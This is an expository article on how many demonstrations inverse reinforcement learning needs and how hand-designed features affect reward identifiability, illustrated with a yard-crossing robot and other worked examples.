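# How Many Demonstrations Inverse Reinforcement Learning Needs, and What Hand-Designed Features Contribute

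## The problem and its basic terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives each situation a number, higher for situations the agent prefers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists study a closely related inverse problem called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

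Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a record of behaviour rarely determines the reward on its own. Designers have therefore often supplied a short list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation that might matter to the agent. The method then only has to estimate how much each feature matters. The number of examples it needs, with or without such a list, depends on what exactly it has to get right.

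### A decision process without a reward

Suppose a robot has watched its owner cross a yard from a gate in the west fence to a gate directly opposite in the east fence, and must now make the same crossing. The yard is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, all grass except for two adjacent squares of mud in the row that joins the gates. A neighbour stands at the fence beside the west gate.

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the 100 squares the robot can stand on) and a set of actions (a move north, south, east or west). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and the chosen action. If every move succeeds, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1; if wheels slip in mud, a move east from a muddy square might succeed seven times in ten. The state must include everything that affects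 what happens next or the reward. The neighbour stands still, so the robot's own square is enough. If the neighbour walked about the yard, each state would need both positions, and there would be 10,000 states.

The model also needs a rule for how far ahead rewards count. This can be a horizon H, a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) allows either or both. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A discount factor therefore acts as a soft horizon. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this to cut endless recordings short. If no reward exceeds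 1 in size, everything after the first log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps can change the total by at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps.

A full Markov decision process also includes a reward function R, which is unknown at the start of IRL. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward. The observed agent is conventionally called the expert, even if the agent is just a person walking across a yard. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert, a sequence of states and usually actions. One crossing of the yard covers perhaps a dozen of the 100 squares that a policy covers.

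### Ng and Russell's problem

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They considered three versions, each more realistic than the last. In the first, the learner knows the expert's entire policy and looks for a table with one reward per state. In the second, the learner still knows the policy, but there may be infinitely many states, so the reward has to be a weighted combination of given functions. In the third, the learner has only a finite set of trajectories, and this is the only version in which the number of demonstrations matters.

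They derived an exact test for the table version, and Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a candidate reward, the test computes the discounted total that follows from each possible first action in each state if the expert's policy chooses every later action. The expert's policy is optimal for that reward exactly when, in every state, the expert's own action gives a total at least as high as every alternative. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The yard has 100 unknown rewards and three inequalities per square, and many different tables satisfy them all, including one with zero everywhere.

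Inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful mainly because people are bad at writing one down. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both of them could drive, but neither believed he could state the weights on these factors. In their experience, engineers tweak a reward by hand until the desired behaviour appears. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the same problem for a car merging into traffic, where a reward of +1 for matching the speed of the other cars captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the gap to the car behind.

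A hand-written reward can also have a best policy that nobody wanted, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says this is extremely difficult to rule out for complicated tasks. In the yard, a designer who wants the robot to keep out of the mud might give it +1 for every step on grass. The robot's best policy is then to stay on the grass forever, which is worth 10, more than any crossing.

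The other practical argument is that a reward should still apply after changes that make a policy useless. If rain moves the mud to another row, the owner's old sequence of moves no longer works, but the owner still dislikes mud. Arora and Doshi make this point about small changes in the transition probabilities. The argument holds only as far as the inferred reward is close to the right one, because, as Rawat and Rust note, two rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

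Some researchers want the reward for its own sake. Ng and Russell hoped to find out what natural systems optimise, and Amin and Singh mention a psychologist watching a mouse in a maze and a marketer watching visitors to a website. Copying the behaviour perfectly would not help in those cases.

### Features and feature expectations

A feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action. The yard has three, each equal to 1 when true and 0 otherwise: "on grass", "in mud" and "next to a person". A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features,

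R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s),

where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the features and the weights w are unknown. The learner now has three numbers to find in place of 100. The price is an assumption, that the owner cares about nothing else.

The straight path across covers ten squares, and the sixth and seventh are mud. The path around the mud covers twelve squares, all of them grass. Both paths begin beside the neighbour. If the first square is step 0 and every move succeeds, the straight path reaches the muddy squares at steps 5 and 6. With γ = 0.9, its discounted total for "in mud" is therefore 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ = 1.12. The table gives all the totals, and its last column gives their weighted sum, using weights of −0.1 for grass, −0.5 for mud and −0.4 for a person.

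| Path | On grass | In mud | Next to a person | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 squares, 5.39 discounted | 2 squares, 1.12 discounted | 1 square, 1.00 discounted | −1.50 |
| Around the mud | 12 squares, 7.18 discounted | none | 1 square, 1.00 discounted | −1.12 |

An owner with these weights takes the detour. The inverse problem is to infer the weights from the path. An observer who sees the owner take the detour, and assumes it was the better path, can conclude that mud weighs more than about 1.6 times as heavily as grass, because the detour adds 1.78 of discounted grass and saves 1.12 of discounted mud. This crossing gives no information about the third weight, since both paths pass the neighbour once, at the same moment.

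Policies can involve chance, and so can the ground, so the general definition uses an average. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent follows π:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

An owner who walks around the mud on three crossings out of four has feature expectations of 6.73 for grass, 0.28 for mud and 1.00 for a person. With a linear reward, a policy's expected total is w · μ(π), the weights times the feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same under any weights, including the owner's true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. The robot doesn't need to find the owner's weights if it can find a policy whose feature expectations match the owner's, and it can estimate the owner's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature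 totals over the recorded crossings.

### How to read a guarantee

That average comes from a limited number of crossings, so it will be somewhat off. Results about sample complexity, the number of samples that is enough, nearly always have the same form: with at least m samples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A simpler problem than IRL shows how m depends on ε and δ. Suppose the aim is only to estimate the share of crossings on which the owner avoids the mud, and the crossings are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) crossings are enough. For an estimate within 0.1 of the true share with 95 per cent probability, that is 185 crossings. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number fourfold, to 738, while cutting the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises it only to 265. Most of the bounds for IRL also rise much faster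 when ε is reduced than when δ is.

The probability comes from the random sampling of demonstrations. With δ = 0.05, at most one set of demonstrations in twenty would be unrepresentative enough for the error to exceed ε. This probability does not measure how likely any particular reward is to be the true one.

ε measures different things in different theorems, so the demonstration counts can be compared only once its meaning in each is clear. Abbeel and Ng measure it in the expert's own reward. Given enough trajectories, the learned policy earns at least the expert's expected total minus ε, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In the yard, the gap between the two paths is 0.38, so a guarantee with ε = 0.5 would allow the robot to go through the mud every time, even after watching its owner go around. With ε = 0.1, it could still go through the mud on about one crossing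 in four. Abbeel and Ng state that their method may meet the guarantee without recovering the true reward.

A sufficient number of demonstrations is also only an upper bound on how many the task requires. It covers the worst case among all the weights and environments the theorem allows, so an ordinary yard may need far fewer. Showing that a method could not have succeeded with fewer demonstrations requires a separate proof of a lower bound.

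### Demonstrations, trials and computation

"Samples" in such a statement can mean different things. Expert demonstrations take up the expert's time. For some tasks they require almost no extra effort, and Gleave and Toyer mention car makers that can learn from their customers' driving. For other tasks, a skilled person needs an afternoon to produce each demonstration.

The learner's own trials in the environment are counted separately from demonstrations. In the classical set-up, the transition probabilities are given and the learner needs no trials. When they are unknown, the robot has to try moves and see where it ends up. This causes wear, and the robot occasionally has to be pulled out of the mud, but it requires no demonstrations from the owner. The number of trials can be large. Rawat and Rust point out that Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, is proven to converge only if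 the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

IRL can also require a lot of computation, because most methods solve a decision process repeatedly. They guess a reward, solve the decision process for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the guess. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm runs a full reinforcement learning routine on every round. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep of the simplest solver takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, when the problem has no special structure to exploit. That is 40,000 operations for the yard, and 400 million if the neighbour walks about. A practical program would need far fewer here, because each move leads to only one or a few squares, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten positions along each of d dimensions, there are 10^d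 states.

Features cut the unknowns in the yard from 100 to three, which directly affects the number of demonstrations needed, but a solver still has to deal with all 100 squares. Rawat and Rust describe a partial exception from econometrics. When the reward is linear in known features, an estimator due to Hotz and Miller avoids solving the process again for each guess at the weights. Instead, it solves one system of linear equations per feature, plus one more, at the start. For the yard, that means four systems of 100 equations. However, the estimator first needs an estimate of how the owner moves from each square. Noise in that estimate makes the final weights less precise, so the need for more demonstrations partly offsets the saving in computation.

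## What would count as enough demonstrations

The owner may only want the robot to cross the yard at least as well as the owner does. Someone studying the owner may want to predict what the owner would do in a different yard, which can require far more. Theorists work with four main targets, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest: performing as well as the expert, reproducing the distribution of the expert's trajectories, finding every reward that explains the expert, and finding a reward that still works when the environment changes.

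### The four targets

J^π(r) is the expected discounted total that policy π earns under reward r, J^E(r) is the expert's total, and J*(r) is the highest total any policy can reach. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is that the learned policy performs as well as the expert to within ε, or J^π(r^E) ≥ J^E(r^E) − ε, where r^E is the expert's true reward. A robot can meet this guarantee without behaving like the owner. Under the weights used earlier, an owner who walks around the mud on three crossings out of four and takes the straight path on the other earns −1.21 on average. A robot that always takes the detour earns −1.12, which is better, but it never takes the straight path.

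Reproducing the distribution means taking each path about as often as the expert does. A robot that does this will perform nearly as well as the expert under any bounded reward. Suppose the robot's probability of any set of trajectories is within 0.01 of the owner's. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, every trajectory's discounted total lies between −10 and 10, so the robot's and owner's average totals can differ by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Maximum entropy methods, a large family of IRL algorithms, assume that in an environment without chance, a trajectory's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). The undiscounted totals in the yard are −1.6 for the detour and −2.2 for the straight path, so the detour would be e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely.

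Finding every reward that explains the expert is harder because rare states matter as much as common ones. A square that the owner reaches only after an unlucky slip hardly affects the distribution of crossings, but the owner's move there can rule out rewards that fit all the owner's other moves. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that in the worst case the number of expert samples must grow in proportion to the number of states.

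To work in a changed environment, a reward has to lead to good behaviour where nobody has watched the expert. Economists often need such rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect depends on how much investors want to trade. In general, no number of demonstrations in the old environment is enough. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that even when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, the candidate rewards can lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

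### Ambiguity that more demonstrations do not remove

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Conversely, Amin and Singh note that a truly indifferent agent can behave in any way, and may happen to behave like an agent with a goal. Their definition of successful identification therefore accepts any answer when the true reward is constant. If the expert is strictly optimal, the scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because doubling every reward doubles every policy's total and leaves the ranking of policies the same.

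Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell's work of 1999 with the result that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts the same amount once discounting applies. Over an endless trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no choice of action can affect it.

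Suppose the yard has two squares, one of grass and one of mud, and the robot can stay or move to the other square. The true reward is 0 for each step that begins on grass and −1 for each that begins in mud. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 for grass and 10 for mud.

| Square and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, move to mud | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
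| Mud, stay | −1 | −1 + 9 − 10 = −2 |
| Mud, move to grass | −1 | −1 + 0 − 10 = −11 |

Under the shaped reward, a robot earns 9 for stepping into the mud and loses 11 for stepping out. If it steps in and straight out again, it earns 9 − 0.9 × 11 = −0.9, the same as under the true reward and less than the 0 it would earn by staying on the grass. A robot that starts in the mud does best to leave under either reward. An expert with the true reward and an expert with the shaped one would therefore behave identically, however long anyone watched them.

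The shaped and true rewards would lead to different behavior if the robot were less patient. With γ = 0.5 and the same shaped numbers, stepping into the mud and staying there earns 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot does that. Under the true reward, it still stays on the grass. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, outside trivial environments, shaping at one discount factor can change the optimal policy at any other.

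A change in the transitions can do similar damage if the learner has stored one number per state and action. Suppose a fence goes up between the two squares, so a robot that tries to leave the grass stays where it is. The stored number for that attempt is still 9, so the robot will push against the fence forever, for a total reward of 90. If the stored reward had also depended on the next state, each failed attempt would be worth 0.

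### The feasible reward set and reward compatibility

Demonstrations cannot single out one reward, so a learner can try to report all the rewards that fit. The feasible reward set contains every reward r under which the expert's policy is optimal, meaning J^E(r) = J*(r). A reward that misses this condition even slightly is outside the set.

Lazzati and colleagues propose a graded measure instead. They define the non-compatibility of a reward as

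J*(r) − J^E(r),

the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible total under that reward. It is zero exactly for the rewards in the feasible set. Their example is a person who makes a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so she always takes the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
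|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misleading | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes both the swapped reward, which is nearly right, and the one that ranks soup far above everything else. Non-compatibility distinguishes them, giving the swapped reward 0.01 and the other 2. But the misleading reward also scores 0.01, and it ranks soup first and a cake she likes last. She never ate the cake or the soup, so her choices contain no information about how they compare.

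A stricter standard would not help. If the misleading reward gave the muffin 1 instead of 0.99, the muffin would tie with the soup, and the reward would belong to the feasible set. The error starts to matter when the café runs out of muffins. A robot that uses the misleading reward to order for her will then bring soup, worth −1 to her, when it could have brought cake, worth 0.99.

Lazzati and Metelli sort the ways of choosing a policy in such a case into three groups. Some methods pick any feasible reward, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible rewards, and a third group chooses the policy with the smallest average loss. In the café, none of these gives a reason to prefer the cake. Swapping the values of cake and soup turns every feasible reward into another feasible reward, so a rule that treats the two alike must rank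 them equally. Averaging can favour the cake only if it starts from a prior belief that people like cake, and that belief does not come from her demonstrations.

A learner has to estimate non-compatibility from limited data. Lazzati and colleagues estimate J^E(r) by averaging over the demonstrations and J*(r) from the learner's own trials, so more demonstrations improve only the estimate of J^E(r). Their guarantee has the usual form, but here ε limits the error in the estimated non-compatibility for every candidate reward at once. The learner then accepts the rewards whose estimate falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it will accept every reward whose true non-compatibility is below 0.05 and reject every reward above 0.15. Between those values, it may reject a reward whose true non-compatibility is below the threshold or accept one whose true non-compatibility is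 above it.

This target is easier to reach than the exact feasible set, but with a loose threshold, a learner can accept rewards that omit something the expert cares about. If a candidate reward for the yard is −0.1 on every square, with no extra penalty for mud, the straight path is best at −0.65, and the owner's detour earns −0.72. The non-compatibility is only 0.07, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 and a good estimate would accept that the owner does not mind mud. If the candidate were −0.5 on every square, it would score 0.33 and be rejected, even though it also treats mud like any other square. Candidate rewards therefore need a common scale before their scores can be usefully compared. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the measure to imperfect experts. If the expert is known to fall short of the optimum by an amount between L and U, a reward scores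 zero whenever the expert's shortfall under it lies in that range.

### What it takes to identify the reward

The main identifiability theorems assume a slightly random expert. An entropy-regularised expert maximises the expected total reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for spreading its choices over several actions. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the total it expects if it takes that action first. We can therefore infer how much better one action is than another from how often the expert chooses each. If the owner turns off the straight path three times as often as continuing along it, turning off is better by λ ln 3, or about 1.1λ. If λ is given, the scale of the reward is no longer ambiguous.

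Even so, one environment is not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the transition probability and the sum runs over the next states s′. The terms in v have the form of shaping with potential −v. In the yard, a reward for each square and action has 400 unknowns. The policy supplies three independent numbers per square, since its four probabilities add up to 1, so it fixes 300 of them and leaves 100 free.

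A second expert with the same reward can supply the rest, if that expert has a different discount factor or acts in an environment with different transitions. Setting the two formulas for r(s, a) equal removes the reward and leaves 400 linear equations in 200 unknowns, the two sets of values v. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is then identified up to an added constant, provided the two environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues give a test for this that a computer can run, in which the matrix of the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, or 199 for the yard. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the condition can fail. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the original and shaped rewards both fit the two experts.

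Rolland and colleagues tried the test on a grid of 100 squares. A random step to a neighbouring square replaced the chosen move with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The matrix passed the test, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor between versions also worked.

These theorems assume that the experts' exact policies are known, which amounts to having unlimited demonstrations, so they don't show how many are needed. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are close to losing rank, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The learner must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that in a toy environment with two experts, for every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour. About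 40 per cent of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts whose reward stays the same throughout an episode of fixed length. The expert has fewer future rewards to consider as the deadline approaches, so the change in its behaviour helps to separate immediate from future reward. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and show that the expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. The yard fails this condition if every move leads to a neighbouring square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, the robot alternates between black and white whatever it does, so a bonus for white squares adds the same total to every path. The robot can break this pattern if pushing against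 the fence leaves it in place. In that case, since every square is at most 18 moves from the west gate, the reward is identifiable up to a constant with an episode of 19 steps or more, provided the expert's policy at every step and any reward at the end are known.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the neighbour walks about the yard and ignores the robot. The owner may enjoy seeing the neighbour near the gate, but nothing the owner does affects how often that happens, so the owner's behaviour never shows this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable whenever part of the state evolves on its own in this way.

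Transfer to a new environment can still succeed without identifying the full reward. The derived condition is that watching an expert in the new environment would add no further information about the reward. In a test on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction, experts from four environments with different wind patterns were not enough to identify the reward. The recovered reward still produced the optimal policy under a fifth wind pattern.

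Features can also remove the ambiguity. In a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states and a productivity level outside the firm's control, two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. This identified the reward exactly, including its additive constant. In the yard, the constant would remain unknown because "on grass" and "in mud" add up to 1 on every square. The investment result also depends on having the right features, which was guaranteed because the model's true reward is a weighted sum of those three.

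## How many demonstrations are needed without features

If every state has its own reward, the learner can't use what it infers about one state to infer the reward of another. The sixth and seventh squares of the straight path are both mud, but without the feature "in mud" the learner treats them as unrelated. It then has a separate unknown reward for each state, and the number of states grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed. If a state records whether each of 20 doors is open or shut, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, and each additional door doubles that number.

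### Seeing every state at least once

Suppose each demonstration visits any given state with probability at least p, and the demonstrations are independent. The probability that N demonstrations all miss one particular state is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With S states, the probability of missing at least one of them is at most S·e^(−pN). This is no more than δ if

N ≥ ln(S/δ)/p.

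For 1,000 states, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 990 demonstrations are enough.

With p fixed, ten times as many states would add only 230 demonstrations, because S appears only inside the logarithm, but p usually falls as S rises. A demonstration of H steps visits at most H different states, so the states' visiting probabilities add up to at most H, and the smallest is at most H/S. Even if the expert spread its visits evenly, the formula would give (S/H)·ln(S/δ). The table shows this best case for 100-step demonstrations and δ = 0.05.

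| Yes-or-no variables | States | Fewest demonstrations that could show every state | Demonstrations given by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 102 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 328 | about 4,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,486 | about 177,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 10.7 million | about 255 million |

Experts with a goal visit some places more often than others. The owner who takes the muddy path on one crossing in four uses only 14 of the yard's 100 squares. The two muddy squares are the least visited of these, with p = 0.25, so 23 crossings cover all 14 with 95 per cent probability. The owner would never visit the other 86, however many crossings were recorded. The demonstrations still limit the rewards in those 86 squares slightly, because a trip through them cannot be worth more than the path the owner chose.

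One visit to a state reveals the expert's policy there only if the expert always takes the same action. If the expert takes some action 5 per cent of the time, the learner needs 59 visits to that state to see the action at least once with 95 per cent probability. Similarly, Lazzati and colleagues report that the number of samples needed by earlier algorithms for small state spaces grows in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min is the probability of the expert's rarest action. A deadline increases the number of visits needed, because the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps. With 20 steps, the yard has 2,000 combinations of square and step.

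### Why the feasible set requires every state

Features let the learner apply what it infers in one state to others, but they do not remove the need to see every state when the goal is to learn the feasible reward set. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for linear MDPs, decision processes whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. In the worst case, the number of expert samples needed still grows in proportion to the number of states, S, even though the linear structure is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to work efficiently with very large state spaces. These samples are easier to use than demonstrations, because the learner can pick any state and see what the expert does there.

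The proof uses a problem with one step, S states and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The only feature is "the action is a₁", so a₁ is worth an unknown weight θ between −1 and 1 in every state, and a₂ is worth 0. For example, suppose the states are the 365 days of a year, and each day a person drinks either tea or coffee. The feature is "the drink is tea", and θ is how much better tea is than coffee.

If the person drinks tea every day, tea must be at least as good as coffee, so the feasible set contains every θ from 0 to 1. Now suppose the person drinks coffee on 9 March and tea on the other days. The other days still require θ ≥ 0, but 9 March requires θ ≤ 0. Only θ = 0 satisfies both, so the feasible set shrinks to a single reward, under which the person has no preferences.

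A learner that has checked 364 days and seen tea on all of them therefore cannot tell which of these two very different sets is correct. If it checks days at random without repeats, it finds a single exception within m days with probability m/365, so it needs 347 days to find the exception with 95 per cent probability. If days can repeat, as they would in random demonstrations, it needs 1,092. Accepting a less accurate answer does not help much, because the rewards θ = 1 and θ = 0 are a full unit apart and any useful tolerance has to separate them.

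With more features, every state the expert visits adds inequalities that the same weights must satisfy. In every state, the features of the chosen actions must score at least as high as those of the rejected ones. Lazzati and colleagues show that if no weights can separate chosen from rejected actions at any step, only the zero reward remains. A single unusual choice by the expert can cause this.

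They also tried to reduce the number of samples needed to learn the feasible set by assuming smoothness. Requiring similar states to have similar features does not help. In the example, the feature does not depend on the date, and the learner still has to check 9 March. Assuming that the expert's chosen actions have similar features in similar states does help, because the learner can then sample one state from each small neighbourhood and infer the expert's action in the rest. However, the number of neighbourhoods may still be huge, and this assumption directly restricts how the expert may behave, which the features alone do not.

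### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem covers recovering the feasible set when the learner must learn the expert's policy from samples. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner that already knows the policy can estimate the set in a linear MDP with a number of trials that depends on the horizon and the number of features, but not on S. This learner needs no demonstrations, because they would give it no information beyond the policy.

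Other targets avoid the problem even when the policy is unknown. Suppose a robot has seen only days with tea and decides to serve tea all year. If the person always drinks tea, the robot is right every day. If the person drinks coffee on 9 March and is optimal, θ must be 0, so the person loses no reward by getting tea that day. The robot performs as well as the expert either way, although it may be wrong about the feasible set.

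The exception also barely affects reward compatibility. If all days are equally likely, the reward θ = 1 has a non-compatibility of 0 for a person who always drinks tea and 1/365, or about 0.003, for a person who drinks coffee on one day. A learner that works to an accuracy of 0.1 can ignore the difference. It only has to estimate the share of days with tea, and 185 random days are enough by the calculation used earlier for the owner's crossings. The number would be the same if there were a million different days.

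The exception has such a large effect on the feasible set because the theorem's basic version assumes a perfectly optimal expert. Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts who fall somewhat short of the optimum, but in their construction the exception then changes the feasible set much less. Suppose the expert may lose up to 0.1 on average. The feasible weights run from −0.1 to 1 for the person who always drinks tea, and from about −0.1003 to 1 for the person with one exception. A learner that must tell these sets apart still has to check nearly every day, but if an error of 0.01 in θ is acceptable, it can report the same set in both cases. The extended theorem therefore shows that arbitrarily precise estimates require a number of samples that depends on S, but this example gives no reason to expect the same requirement at ordinary levels of accuracy.

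### Estimating the value of every possible reward

Without features, even the easier target of reward compatibility comes with a guarantee that grows with the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues call their algorithm for estimating non-compatibility CATY-IRL. In a tabular setting, where each state is treated separately, the number of demonstrations that is enough for every possible reward at once is of order

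H³SA/ε²,

with A the number of actions, leaving out logarithmic factors.

The derivation starts with one fixed reward. If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, the total for a demonstration lies between −H and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, a number of demonstrations of order (H²/ε²)·log(1/δ) is enough to estimate the expert's average total, and this number does not depend on S. For a finite list of M candidate rewards, dividing the allowed probability of failure δ among them replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ), so the number of demonstrations grows only logarithmically with M.

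A general reward table has a separate entry for each state, action and step, or SAH entries in all. The error in the estimated total is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is largest for a table in which every entry is either +1 or −1. The learner therefore only has to check the 2^(SAH) tables of this kind, although infinitely many tables are possible. Splitting δ equally among them makes the logarithm roughly SAH, and multiplying this by H²/ε² gives the bound.

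In the yard, with four actions and 20 steps, a table has 8,000 entries. By this argument, with δ = 0.05, a list of 1,000 candidate rewards requires about 2.6 times as many demonstrations as a single reward, and covering every possible table requires about 1,270 times as many as a single reward.

The number of demonstrations needed also grows with S because estimation errors in individual states can add up. Suppose a demonstration consists of one step that lands in any of S states with equal probability. After N demonstrations, the estimated frequency of each state is typically off by about √(1/(SN)). If the reward is +1 wherever the estimate is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, the S errors add up to about √(S/N). Keeping this total below ε takes roughly S/ε² demonstrations. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 demonstrations with 100 states, and about 100 million with 20 yes-or-no variables,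 which define about a million states.

This table of rewards depends on which sample happened to be drawn, and hardly anyone would propose it as a description of what a person wants. The guarantee covers it because a tabular learner has no basis for ruling out any reward. If the reward is known to be linear in d features, d replaces SA in the bound.

The bound of order H³SA/ε² also gives only a sufficient number of demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues note that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, existing methods can remove the factor A and reduce H³ to H^(3/2), though the number still grows in proportion to the number of states, S. They prove a lower bound that matches their algorithm, but it applies to the learner's own trials, not to demonstrations. To classify every possible reward, any algorithm needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² trials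 in the worst case, which grows with the square of S.

### Bounds that count transitions

Some well-known bounds on the sample complexity of IRL do not count demonstrations. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) derives an upper bound of O(n² log(nk)) samples for n states and k actions. The learner is given the expert's complete policy and must find a reward under which that policy is optimal. It does not know the transition probabilities, so each sample is an observation of which state follows a given action in a given state.

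The theorem requires the robot to know what the owner does in each square, so these samples alone are not enough, however many the robot collects. Demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given square cannot supply the samples, because they never show what the other actions would lead to.

The method builds on Ng and Russell's inequalities, whose coefficients the learner has to estimate because they depend on the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every inequality with a margin of at least β. If every estimated coefficient is within β/2 of its true value, the reward their method finds also satisfies the true inequalities. If β is zero, the smallest estimation error can make the inequalities contradict each other, and no finite number of samples guarantees success.

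An error in the transition probabilities can grow by a factor of up to 2((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² on its way into the coefficients. This factor is roughly proportional to n. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples m, the factor enters the bound squared. The full condition is

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ),

where α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step.

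The short form, n² log(nk), treats α and β as constants. But n states cannot each have a probability above 1/n, so α has to shrink as n grows, and the full expression grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk). The constants are also large. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.005, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10^15 transitions. The formula is a useful guide to how the requirement grows, but not for planning an experiment.

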